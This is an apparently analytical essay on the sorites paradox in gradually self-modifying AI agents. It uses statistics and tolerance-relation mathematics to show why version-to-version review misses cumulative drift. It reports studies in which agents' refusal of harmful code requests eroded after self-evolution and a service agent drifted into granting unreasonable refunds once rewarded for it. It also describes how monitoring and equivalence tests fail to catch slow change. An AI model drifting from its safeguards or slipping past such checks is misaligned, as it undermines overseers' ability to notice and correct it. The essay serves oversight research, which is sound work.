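# The sorites problem in gradually self-modifying agents: when each version matches the last but not the first

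## The problem: each change is too small to notice, but the total is not

The sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, is an ancient puzzle about how small differences add up. A million grains of wheat make a heap and one grain does not, yet no single grain seems to make the difference. The same problem can arise with an artificial agent that keeps changing. An agent here is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through tasks over many actions and uses tools such as a code editor. Suppose an agent rewrites a little of its own code every night, and every morning a reviewer compares it with the previous day's version and finds no difference. After a year, the agent may behave nothing like the original, even though all 365 reviews found no change.

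A *version* is the agent between two changes, including its code, prompts, memory and weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). The first version is v0. A *step* is a single change that turns one version into the next, and a *chain* is the sequence of versions that successive steps produce. Two versions *match* when a stated test fails to tell them apart. *Drift* is the distance between the current version and a fixed reference version, often v0.

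### Three kinds of step

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. In each of 80 iterations, an existing agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent then attempts tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing software. The language model never changed, and most changes to the code around it were mundane, such as viewing a file by lines instead of whole, or making several attempts at a task and picking the best. The score still rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Two agents in the chain from the first to the best scored lower than their parents. So a real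 chain can get worse at some steps, and a large total change may be what the designers wanted. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists similar later agents, including Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works.

Model compression reduces the memory or computation a network needs by deleting weights or storing them less precisely. Suppose a developer deletes the 5% of remaining weights closest to zero, retrains briefly, checks that accuracy has not changed, and repeats. After twenty rounds, all of which passed the check, only about 36% of the original weights remain (0.95^20).

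In memory consolidation, the agent condenses records of past work into shorter notes or strategies and consults them later, while its weights stay the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent distil strategies from its own runs for three rounds, then tested it on a benchmark of requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests before the three rounds, but only 54.4% when given the distilled strategies.

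Shao and colleagues measured this large total only before and after, and a 45-point change over three rounds can't have come entirely from steps too small to notice. In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds and then collapsed at round 60, after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Anyone comparing neighbouring test results would notice a break like that, so no paradox arises. Their evidence from self-training fits the gradual pattern better. They ran 200 training steps on models that set and solved their own coding problems, and tested safety every ten steps. The share of safe responses trended downwards throughout, but they show the trend as a smoothed curve, which is stronger evidence of a gradual decline than of how much any two neighbouring results differed.

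### The heap

Historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC, and its name comes from *soros*, Greek for heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets it out as a chain of simple inferences:

- One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
- If one grain does not make a heap, two grains do not.
- If two grains do not, three do not, and so on up to a million.
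- Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

Each inference has the form "P; if P then Q; therefore Q", which is one of the safest forms in logic. The argument also works in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap.

The Encyclopedia gives three conditions for an argument of this type. There must be a finite series of values along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, such as number of grains for "heap" or height for "tall". Neighbours in the series must differ slightly or imperceptibly. The word must be true of the first item and false of the last. The argument applies to more than heaps, and the Encyclopedia quotes Dorothy Edgington on the dieter who does not care about the difference one chocolate will make.

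In the "forced march" version of the paradox, a competent speaker goes through the series in order and must give a verdict on every item. Having said that one grain is not a heap, she has no apparent reason to change her verdict at two grains, or at three, and if she never changes it, she will end up denying that a million grains are a heap. A reviewer who approves each version of an agent because it matches the version approved yesterday is in a very similar position. Inertia may make this worse. *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, which analyses the paradox through an observer's perceptions and reports, suggests that someone who has taken the trouble to decide that there is a heap will probably not change her mind when one grain is removed.

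### Three claims that cannot all be true

We need a few terms for relations to state the agent version precisely. A relation is *reflexive* if everything is related to itself, and *symmetric* if b is related to a whenever a is related to b. It is *transitive* if a is related to c whenever a is related to b and b is related to c. A relation with all three properties is an *equivalence relation*, and it sorts things into classes that do not overlap. For example, "was born on the same day as" sorts people into one class for each date of birth. "Lives within a mile of" is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. If a row of houses half a mile apart crosses a continent, every household lives within a mile of the next, but the first does not live within a mile of the last.

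Identity is normally thought to belong with birthdays. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which looks for rules that decide when an AI system persists through change, starts from the intuition that identity is an equivalence relation. Now take a chain from v0 to v20 and consider three claims:

1. Each version is the same agent as the version right after it.
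2. Being the same agent is transitive.
3. The last version is not the same agent as the first.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. If v0 is the same agent as v1, and v1 is the same agent as v2, then by transitivity v0 is the same agent as v2. Applying transitivity nineteen times in this way makes v0 the same agent as v20, which contradicts the last claim. Philosophers disagree about which claim to give up.

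People sometimes invoke the sorites without first establishing that the endpoints differ. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) compares two ways of moving a human mind into a machine: replacing neurons piece by piece, or scanning the brain and making a copy. The paper considers the objection that its argument is merely a sorites, and replies that a real sorites starts from the undisputed premise that the endpoints differ. If that is still in dispute, there is no sorites yet. The same applies to agents. Looking at the steps one at a time will never establish that v20 differs from v0, so someone has to compare those two versions directly.

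### Poincaré's three weights

The heap depends on a word with a blurred edge. The same structure can arise without any vague word, from nothing more than a measurement of limited sensitivity. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1902), in *La Science et l'hypothèse*, translated as *Science and Hypothesis*, gave the standard example. A person holds a weight A of 10 grammes and a weight B of 11 grammes and feels no difference. Between B and a weight C of 12 grammes the person again feels no difference. But A and C are easy to tell apart. Written out as the senses report it:

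A = B, B = C, A < C

Poincaré called this the formula of the "physical continuum", and he found it intolerable because two things equal to a third should equal each other. He concluded that A does differ from B, and B from C, but that our senses are too coarse to detect the differences. In his account, mathematicians invented the continuum of exact numbers because they needed to remove this contradiction.

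Poincaré thought a better instrument would help only up to a point. A microscope lets the observer tell A from B, but then some new item D turns up between them that the observer can't tell from either. Greater sensitivity lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. He defined a physical continuum as a system of elements in which one can pass from any element to any other through a series, each member of which is indistinguishable from the one before. A chain of agent versions is such a series if each version matches the one before.

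Whether an observer notices a change also depends on how often they look. *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (2026) describes sand pouring out at one grain per millisecond while an observer looks once per second. The thousand grains that accumulate between looks may make a perceptible difference even though no single grain does. A reviewer who compares each version of a changing agent with the one before it is using the shortest interval, and so has the least change to notice.

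### A chain from v0 to v20

A hypothetical agent passes through 21 versions, v0 to v20. v0 refuses 95% of a certain class of harmful requests, such as requests for working malware. Each step lowers the refusal rate by one percentage point, so v20 refuses 75%.

| Version | Refusal rate | Change from previous version | Change from v0 | Harmful requests answered, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 95% | – | – | 50 |
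| v1 | 94% | −1 point | −1 point | 60 |
| v5 | 90% | −1 point | −5 points | 100 |
| v10 | 85% | −1 point | −10 points | 150 |
| v15 | 80% | −1 point | −15 points | 200 |
| v20 | 75% | −1 point | −20 points | 250 |

Suppose the reviewer's test cannot detect a difference of one point but readily detects a difference of twenty. Then v0 matches v1, v1 matches v2, and so on up to v20, but v0 does not match v20. This is Poincaré's formula with more terms in the middle. Someone who reads only the column of changes from the previous version sees the same reassuring entry twenty times, even though the agent has gone from answering 50 harmful requests in a thousand to answering 250.

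The example is simpler than real cases. Its steps are all equal and all go in the same direction, unlike the dips in the Darwin Gödel Machine's lineage or the sudden collapse of the refund-granting agent. It also tracks only one number, and an agent whose refusal rate stayed constant could be changing in many other ways.

### How much has changed, and is it the same agent?

It is easy to confuse the question of how to describe a chain of small changes that add up to a large one with the question of whether v20 is still the same agent as v0. The first is a matter of tests, distances and records, and it involves no paradox. Matching is not transitive, just as living within a mile of someone is not, so twenty matches in a row don't guarantee that v0 and v20 match. The second question does raise the paradox, because transitivity is very hard to give up for identity.

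How much an agent has changed and whether it is still the same agent are separate questions. v20 answers five times as many harmful requests as v0, whether we call it the old agent in a worse state or a new agent. People can also accept a measurement and still disagree about identity. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable. The provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians think it is so different that it needs a full new assessment. Measuring accuracy again would not resolve their disagreement. The answer matters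 because the European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification".

Very little published work applies the sorites paradox to artificial agents. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) comes closest to stating the problem. It uses the term "compositional drift" for locally reasonable updates that add up to a course of behaviour nobody authorised. Tallam measures total drift as a weighted sum of the changes in an agent's layers, from its original training up to its memory, and argues that the danger arises when total drift grows faster than the part overseers can observe. In a narrower experiment, Tallam rewrote a cautious agent's self-description to make it decisive, let it accumulate memories, and then restored the original text. About two-thirds of the behavioural shift remained. This is limited evidence, since the experiment used only five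 test tasks and one family of models. It also began with one large edit, so it shows little about how small ones accumulate.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) also comes close to the sorites problem. It predicts that changes people find acceptable one at a time may accumulate into "identity drift" in a robot or companion they have known for years, but notes that this still needs long-term studies. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) approaches persistence through algebra and the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). He argues that a change counts as a modification of *the same* system only if some structure stays fixed throughout. For ordinary software, that structure is outside the program, in things such as source control and institutional records. A system that can strongly modify itself may be able to rewrite the criteria by which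 anyone would recognise it.

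## Fixing the test that says two versions match

In the example chain, the reviewer's test missed every drop of one percentage point but detected the total drop of twenty. A more sensitive test would have detected the first drop, and a less sensitive one might have missed the total, so saying that two versions match means little without stating the test. "Indistinguishable" also needs defining, because people use it for three different findings: identical behaviour on every test, a difference below some threshold, and a statistical test that fails to reject equality.

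### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

The strictest test is identical behaviour. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) apply it to agents that always respond in the same way to the same history of observations, rewards and actions. They call two such agents "traditionally equivalent" if both take the same action after every history that could arise for the first one, and they prove that this is an equivalence relation. So if each version in a chain is equivalent to the one before in this sense, the last version behaves the same as the first, however long the chain is.

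Even "every test" covers only tests of a certain kind. Alexander and colleagues describe two agents that no ordinary environment can distinguish. One always takes action a. The other does the same, except after one particular history in which it has just taken action b. It never takes b, so the exception never applies. But an environment that can simulate the agent can feed it that impossible history and detect the difference, and so can an engineer who runs the agent on an edited log. Nobody can run every possible test on a real agent. Most agents that use language models also choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged version may answer the same prompt in two ways.

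A threshold is easier to work with. Suppose two versions match if their true refusal rates differ by less than 1.5 percentage points. Then a version with a 95% refusal rate matches one at 94%, and that one matches a third at 93%, but the first does not match the third, so the relation is not transitive.

Nobody knows the true rates, so reviewers usually run a sample of prompts on each version and test whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. If they don't, the test "fails to reject" equality. Matching by this test isn't transitive either, since small gaps usually pass and large ones usually don't. The test is also less stable than a threshold on the true rates. At the 5% level, it rejects about one in twenty comparisons between a version and an unchanged copy of itself. Two reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on the same pair, and a pair that matches at 1,000 prompts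 may fail at 10,000 although neither version has changed.

### What 1,000 prompts can detect

Suppose the reviewer runs 1,000 harmful prompts on each version, with fresh prompts every time. If the true refusal rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

where n is the number of prompts per version. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects equality when the observed gap exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. Refusal rates near 75% vary more from sample to sample than rates near 95%, so the test gets weaker as the agent gets worse.

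| | Near 95% | Near 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap needed to reject, with 1,000 prompts per version | about 2 points | 3.8 points |
| Chance of catching a true drop of one point | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 12 |
| Prompts per version for an 80% chance of catching it | about 8,150 | about 29,000 |

The bottom row comes from n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)², where 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of p₁ − p₂. Because that difference is squared in the denominator, halving the size of the steps roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

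Over the whole chain, about two of the twenty neighbour tests will reject on average, and the chance of at least one rejection is close to 90%. But if the tests are independent, an agent that hasn't changed at all still has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of triggering at least one false alarm. One or two rejections are therefore weak evidence of drift, and a busy reviewer could easily dismiss them. The usual correction, dividing the 5% level by the number of tests, brings the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but it also lowers the chance of catching a one-point drop to about 2% when scores are near 95%.

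Comparing v0 directly with v20 is far easier. A twenty-point gap is about thirteen standard errors, so a comparison with 1,000 prompts per version will almost always detect it.

### Showing that two versions are close

A reviewer who wants two versions to match can run fewer prompts, since a small enough sample will rarely reveal a difference. An equivalence test removes this incentive. The reviewer sets a margin in advance, say two points, and assumes the true difference is at least that large. The versions pass only if there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. The standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests whether the new version could be worse by the margin or more and whether it could be better by the margin or more. Rejecting both possibilities at the 5% level is equivalent to finding that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

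A comparison can find no difference between two versions without showing that they are equivalent, and it can also show that they are equivalent while detecting a small difference. The table shows the case where each sample's score exactly equals the version's true rate.

| Comparison | Prompts per version | 90% interval for the change, in points | Difference found at 5%? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
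|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 and an unchanged copy | 1,000 | −1.6 to +1.6 | No | Yes |
| v0 and v1 | 1,000 | −2.7 to +0.7 | No | Not shown |
| v0 and v1 | 10,000 | −1.5 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| v0 and v20 | 1,000 | −22.5 to −17.5 | Yes | Not shown |

With 1,000 prompts, the comparison of v0 and v1 is inconclusive. A review log that allows only "match" and "no match" can't record that result accurately. In *Active Neural Matter*, Chen and Yu (2026) test whether a summary of an AI workflow's history preserves its later responses. They use three verdicts instead of two: rejection, support within a fixed tolerance, and unresolved.

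With 10,000 prompts, v0 and v1 are detectably different but also equivalent within the margin, and these two results are compatible. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports the same pattern in real models. Twelve models performed equivalently in the two languages within a margin of ten points, but a separate test detected gaps of up to 4.8 points for four of them.

Published claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and not one had stated a numerical margin in advance. He also worked out how many test items such a claim needs when both models answer the same items:

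n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a compressed model and its original typically disagree on 14% of items, with one right and the other wrong. At that rate, a margin of two points requires 2,164 items and a margin of one point requires 8,656. GPQA is a harder exam but needs only 749 items for a two-point margin, because the models disagree on a smaller share of them. Testing both models on the same items reduces the number needed. Across the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, treating the two runs as independent samples would have required about four times as many items.

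However, these counts are too low for the 80% power that Singh states. His formula assumes a true difference of zero. In that case, the test can fail because the estimate is too close to either the upper or the lower margin, so the chance of passing is only about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the MMLU count to about 3,000. As Singh points out, any real difference between the models raises the required count further.

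In 145 of his comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. Two versions of an agent could likewise both refuse 95% of harmful requests but differ in which 5% they answer. The scoring rule also has to stay fixed. In a small side experiment, Singh changed only the filter that extracts final answers from a model's output, and the model's measured accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

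A margin needs a reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose a margin of five points because the groups of models it compared lay 30 to 48 points apart, and it repeated the analysis at three and seven. It also tested all 28 pairs among the eight models in one of those groups. Seven comparisons between neighbours would have linked all eight models, but would not have shown that the first was close to the last. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derived its margins from data it had already collected, so it uses them only to state which effects the data rule out. It adds that its bounds "do not constrain the slow accumulation of sub-bound residues across repeated pipeline generations".

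Even a well-chosen margin can miss gradual drift. Being within two points isn't transitive, so each version can be within two points of the last while the final version is far from the first. Suppose an agent loses one point at each of twenty steps. With about 6,400 prompts per version for scores near 95%, or 23,000 for scores near 75%, each step has an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a two-point margin. Those passes would be correct, but the agent would still have lost twenty points by the end. Repeated non-inferiority tests, which check only whether the new version is worse, have the same weakness.

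### Telling two matching versions apart through a third

Two versions can match each other even if a third version matches only one of them. With the 1.5-point threshold and known true refusal rates, v5 at 90% matches v6 at 89%. v4, at 91%, matches v5 but not v6. Comparing v5 and v6 with v4 therefore distinguishes them, even though comparing them with each other does not.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman built a definition of identity on this idea in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951). Two perceived qualities, such as two shades of red, are the same if and only if they match exactly the same qualities. Having the same list of matches is an equivalence relation even when matching is not, because it is identity between lists. In the example chain, v0 matches itself and v1, v1 matches v0, itself and v2, and so on, so all 21 lists are different. Goodman's criterion therefore restores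 transitivity, but only by counting every version as distinct.

Timothy Williamson, in *Identity and Discrimination* (1990), treats telling two things apart as coming to know that they are distinct. On that view, what a reviewer can distinguish depends on which versions she has kept. If she stored v4, she can tell v5 from v6, but she may have no way to do so if she deleted it.

Noise makes the method much less useful in practice. With 1,000 prompts per version, a test would reject equality between v4 and v6 about 32% of the time, and between v4 and v5 about 12% of the time, so a single result in which v4 matched v5 but not v6 would prove little. The reviewer could repeat the comparisons until the difference in rejection rates became clear, but she could just as well use those prompts for a larger direct test of v5 against v6. The method is more useful when she already has a large set of results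 for the third version.

### Perceptions and reports

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern argues in *Intransitivity and Vagueness* that indistinguishability can be transitive if we distinguish what an observer perceives from what she reports. His example is a robot that tastes coffee. Its sensor registers sugar in units of ten grains, so 0 to 9 grains give a reading of 0, 10 to 19 give a reading of 1, and so on. If nothing else were involved, cups with the same reading would form separate classes and there would be no puzzle.

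Halpern then adds noise of up to four grains, which means that two tastings of the same cup can give neighbouring readings. A sensible robot will therefore report two cups as equally sweet whenever their readings differ by no more than one. Readings of 0 and 1 count as the same, and so do 1 and 2, but 0 and 2 do not. The reports are intransitive. (Halpern writes that cups eighteen grains apart will always get different reports. By his own rule that takes 28, since cups with 5 and 23 grains can give readings of 0 and 1.)

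"Gave the same reading" is an equivalence relation, but it relates tastings rather than cups alone. A tasting is a particular cup tasted at a particular time by a robot in a particular state. Halpern concludes that intransitive reports don't show that the underlying perceptions are intransitive.

This solves less of the reviewer's problem than it seems to. Her readings are scores, such as 948 refusals out of 1,000. "Got the same score" is transitive, but it compares test runs rather than versions, and v0 could easily score 943 in one run and 957 in the next. To compare versions, she has to allow for that noise by counting scores within some margin of each other as a match, and matching within a margin isn't transitive. The agent has also drifted by twenty points, however anyone describes her perceptions.

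Recording the scores as well as the verdicts would make the drift visible. Twenty entries reading "no difference found" show no sign of it, but a plot of the scores would show a fall from about 950 to about 750.

Halpern similarly replaces the claim that removing a grain never destroys a heap with the claim that an observer who has just reported a heap will report one again after a grain is removed. In any complete run, the new claim fails at some point, because she eventually stops reporting a heap. But that point depends on her state at the time, so no particular number of grains marks the boundary. Likewise, the reviewer running the twenty tests will probably reject at some step, and a colleague with fresh prompts will probably reject at a different one. Neither has found the point where the agent really changed, because it changed by the same amount at every step.

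### Agents as judges of each other

A test can also be a conversation. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, let any agent take any of the roles. Agent B talks to an unknown partner, which is with equal probability either another copy of B or an agent A instructed to imitate B. A passes if B guesses correctly no more than 1/2 + ε of the time, where ε is the advantage over guessing that the test allows. A may imitate B well while B imitates A badly, so passing is a relation that can lack symmetry as well as transitivity.

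If A passes against B, and B passes against C, A may still fail against C. Mitropolsky and colleagues explain that A can imitate B's skills, including B's ability to imitate C, only when B's questions call for them, and C may ask very different questions. If A's imitation of B were statistically close to B in every possible context, and B's imitation of C equally close to C, the two errors would simply add, but nobody can check every context.

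Their main theorem needs less than that, though it still needs a good deal. Let α and β be B's advantage in judging A and C's advantage in judging B. Three further conditions come in:

- When B acts as judge, it must, with probability at least ζ, start the imitation game for C itself and carry on as if it were C.
- When B plays C as a judge, its behaviour must be within a statistical distance γ of C's own.
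- Except with probability δ, A must imitate C at least as well when asked directly as when asked to imitate B imitating C.

If B also does no worse than guessing in the remaining games, A passes against C with an allowance of

ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ

If α, β, γ and δ are all 0.01 and ζ is 0.5, the allowance is 0.05, five times the allowance in either original game. Mitropolsky and colleagues do not claim that current language models meet these conditions.

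If a single outside judge runs all the games and always questions its partners in the same way, the allowance for A against C simplifies to α + β, under some minor assumptions. This is weaker than the transitivity of an equivalence relation, because the allowance grows with every link. Over twenty steps, each with an advantage of one percentage point over chance, the bound reaches twenty points, so the judge could be right 70% of the time when telling v0 from v20.

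They also ran the game on nine language models, with 25 to 40 trials per condition. At the strictest setting, where an agent passes only if the judge does no better than chance, the relation was just under 60% transitive. Some of the failures may be sampling noise, since each condition had so few trials. Looser settings brought the figure towards 100%, but at the loosest every agent passes against every other, which makes the relation trivially transitive.

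The results also depended heavily on the judge. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude was right in 40% of games with one turn and in 90% of games with three or more. GPT-5.4 mistook a copy of itself for a different model in 32 of 39 games. So an agent is not necessarily a good judge of whether its successor is still like it. A reviewer who uses an agent as the judge should at least keep the judge and the number of turns constant.

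### Testing whether two language models are the same

Most of the statistical work on this question comes from people who buy access to a model over the internet and want to know what they are getting. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat it as a two-sample test. They collect answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy and from the paid service, then test whether answers from different sources are less alike than answers from the same source. Their preferred measure counts the positions where two answers contain the same token (a word or piece of a word). With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compression and hidden watermarks. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024.

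The test also detected training more than half the time after only 42 optimisation steps at a low learning rate, so it might well detect a single step of an agent's self-training. However, what it can detect depends on the chosen features. If they record only whether each answer passes an automatic check, the test detects only changes in accuracy. Even the token-matching measure can give a distance of zero between two different distributions, and it was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision ones.

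Later methods need less data or use more information. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that takes one answer from the service and typically a hundred from a trusted local copy, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the service and the copy are running the same model, the ranks should spread out evenly.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Its method compares each window of 24 samples with the window just before it, and raises an alarm when the difference far exceeds the recent average difference. This works well for sudden changes, such as a provider replacing a model overnight. But it can miss slow drift, just as a reviewer can who compares each version only with the last. Steady drift would also raise the average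 difference, making an alarm less likely.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem by comparing the model with a stored record of its first answers. They look for "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. When the randomness of sampling is set to its minimum, the model alternates between the tied tokens, and even a tiny change to its weights can break the tie. They prove that as the randomness approaches zero, small changes become almost impossible to detect on a prompt where one token is clearly the most likely, and extremely easy to detect on nearly any border input. So the same two versions can match on one prompt and differ plainly on another. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that also use only the model's output.

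Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test whether a service is running the model it advertises by asking it to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. With five such questions and 250 requests, the test detected substitution at high rates across 240 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute.

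None of these tests measures whether a change matters. An agent's favourite colour may shift without any change in what it refuses, and an agent that rewrites itself nightly will fail a sufficiently sensitive equality test after each rewrite. The tests are better suited to confirming that something has not changed, such as an archived copy of v0 on an outside server. Even there, the reviewer has to decide what counts as the same thing. Miao and colleagues found that changing the configuration around a model, such as its system prompt, could make their test report a difference although the model itself was unchanged. That result is a false alarm for a customer checking which model she has paid for, but it reflects a real change between versions if the agent's version includes its prompts and memory.

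## Recording matches as a relation that need not be transitive

Twenty-one versions form 210 pairs. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before checks 20 of those pairs, and in the example chain all 20 match. A fuller record shows whether each of the 210 pairs matches. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have studied such records for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and their results show what a reviewer can conclude from them when matching isn't transitive.

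To exclude noise, suppose the reviewer knows every version's true refusal rate and counts two versions as matching if their rates differ by at most 3 percentage points. Then v0, which has a rate of 95%, matches v1, v2 and v3 but not v4, which has a rate of 91%.

### Tolerance relations and their blocks

A *tolerance relation* is any relation that is reflexive and symmetric, whether or not it is transitive. A *tolerance space* is a set together with such a relation. Christopher Zeeman formally introduced the idea in 1962 for a geometry of vision, in which two points are within tolerance if the eye can't tell them apart. The survey *Tolerance spaces* (2012) traces the idea to Poincaré's physical continuum, although Zeeman did not mention him.

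Matching within 3 points is a tolerance. Of the 210 pairs, 57 match: 20 are one step apart, 19 are two and 18 are three. Some tests don't give a tolerance, though. Significance tests on fresh prompts can break reflexivity, and imitation games can break symmetry. When that happens, the reviewer first has to settle on one verdict per pair, for instance by pooling repeated runs.

A *block* is a set of versions that all match one another and that no further version could join. Here the 18 blocks are v0–v3, v1–v4 and so on up to v17–v20. They overlap heavily, so that v10, for example, belongs to four of them. A list of blocks holds the same information as a list of matching pairs, because two versions match exactly when some block contains both. If matching were transitive, no two blocks would overlap, and the blocks would be the equivalence classes.

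Zeeman also extended tolerance from single items to sets. Two sets are within tolerance if every member of each matches at least one member of the other. The set of v3, v10 and v17 is within tolerance of the entire chain, since v3 matches everything from v0 to v6, v10 everything from v7 to v13, and v17 everything from v14 to v20. So an archive of these three versions contains a match for every version that ran, even though no two of the three match each other.

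### Giving two matching versions the same update

Algebraists use "tolerance" in a stricter sense. When a set comes with operations, such as addition, they also require that replacing each input to an operation with a matching one gives a matching result. For agents the natural operation is an update, such as a batch of training data or a day's new memories. The stricter sense then requires that two matching versions still match after both receive the same update.

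Even if every update is small, two matching versions may no longer match after the same update. In *Tolerance Automata*, Arbib (1967) studied machines that change state as inputs arrive. Given a tolerance on the states, he calls such a machine a tolerance automaton if every input moves it to a state within tolerance of its current one. If we treat versions as states and updates as inputs, an agent that always matches its predecessor is a tolerance automaton. Suppose two versions refuse 90% and 88% of harmful requests, so they match. The same training batch raises the first to 93% and lowers the second to 85%. Each new version matches its own predecessor, but the two new versions are 8 points apart, too far apart to match.

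Arbib proves that things can't get worse than this in a single update. The two new versions are always within three matches of each other, because the first matches its predecessor, which matches the other predecessor, which matches the second new version. Repeating the argument gives a limit of five matches after two updates and 2n + 1 after n, so the guarantee soon becomes useless.

Arbib calls a machine that preserves matches a 1-tolerance automaton. He shows that it preserves them through any sequence of inputs, so a small difference between two starting states never grows into a large one. That would be useful to a company that runs many slightly different copies of an agent and updates them all together, but it doesn't limit how far each copy drifts from its own starting point. If each update lowers a version's refusal rate by one point, two versions that start two points apart stay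 two points apart, and both lose twenty points in twenty updates.

Arbib also shows how to construct the smallest tolerance under which every state matches its successor and matching states still match after receiving the same input. The construction starts with all pairs of a state and its successor, applies each possible input to both members of each pair, adds the resulting pairs, and repeats until no new pairs appear, which always happens for a finite machine. If the resulting tolerance matches a version at 95% with one at 75%, any other tolerance that meets both conditions must match them too. In the extreme case, every state matches every other, which Arbib calls the "smudge" tolerance.

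His paper also covers tests of limited length. Suppose two states match if the machine's outputs are close for every sequence of up to K inputs. After one shared input, the outputs are only guaranteed to be close for sequences of up to K − 1. So if two versions match in a test with ten-turn conversations, the match is guaranteed for one fewer turn after each turn they share.

### One scale and a fixed threshold

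Economists traditionally assumed that indifference is transitive, so that options fall into classes within which a person has no preference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that this requires people to discriminate perfectly between options. He illustrated the objection with a sorites series. Somebody prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, the first with one cube of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker is indifferent between any cup and the next, but not between the first and the last.

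Luce's *semiorders* describe this kind of preference. They start from a relation with a direction, which for refusal rates we can call "clearly higher than". Two versions match when neither is clearly higher than the other. The relation is a semiorder if it meets three conditions:

- Nothing is clearly higher than itself.
- If a is clearly higher than b, and c is clearly higher than d, then a is clearly higher than d or c is clearly higher than b.
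- If a is clearly higher than b, and b is clearly higher than c, then any other item d is either clearly lower than a or clearly higher than c.

In *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement* (1958), the logician Dana Scott and the philosopher Patrick Suppes proved that, for a finite set, these conditions hold exactly when each item can be given a number such that a is clearly higher than b if and only if a's number exceeds b's by more than some fixed threshold. A reviewer who has only a table of verdicts can therefore check whether a single hidden score could have produced them all.

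The hidden score can be a transformation of the refusal rate. With 1,000 prompts per version, a significance test requires a wider gap in refusal rate near 75% than near 95%, so its verdicts don't fit a single threshold on that rate. Statisticians often replace a proportion p with arcsin √p, which makes the sampling noise nearly the same at every level. Both gaps are roughly 0.04 on that scale, so one threshold there fits the verdicts.

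Unequal testing can break the pattern. Suppose the reviewer tests most versions with 1,000 prompts but v10 with only 50. Comparisons with v10 will usually miss a gap of less than about 10 points, so v10 matches v2, v11 and v18, which score 93%, 84% and 77%. Those three clearly differ from one another, which violates the third condition. No single score with a fixed threshold can produce such a record, even though the agent changed along one dimension.

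"Clearly higher than" is always transitive in a semiorder, although matching need not be. If the reviewer finds v0 clearly higher than v4, and v4 clearly higher than v8, she can conclude that v0 is clearly higher than v8 without comparing the two. She can't make this inference from a log of neighbour tests, because it contains only matches.

### Versions that differ in several respects

Agents can be compared in other respects besides refusal rate. Arbib combines tolerances by counting two items as matching overall if they match in every respect. The combined relation is also a tolerance, but it may no longer correspond to closeness on any single scale.

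| Version | Refusal rate | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 52% |
| C | 92% | 50% |
| D | 90% | 48% |

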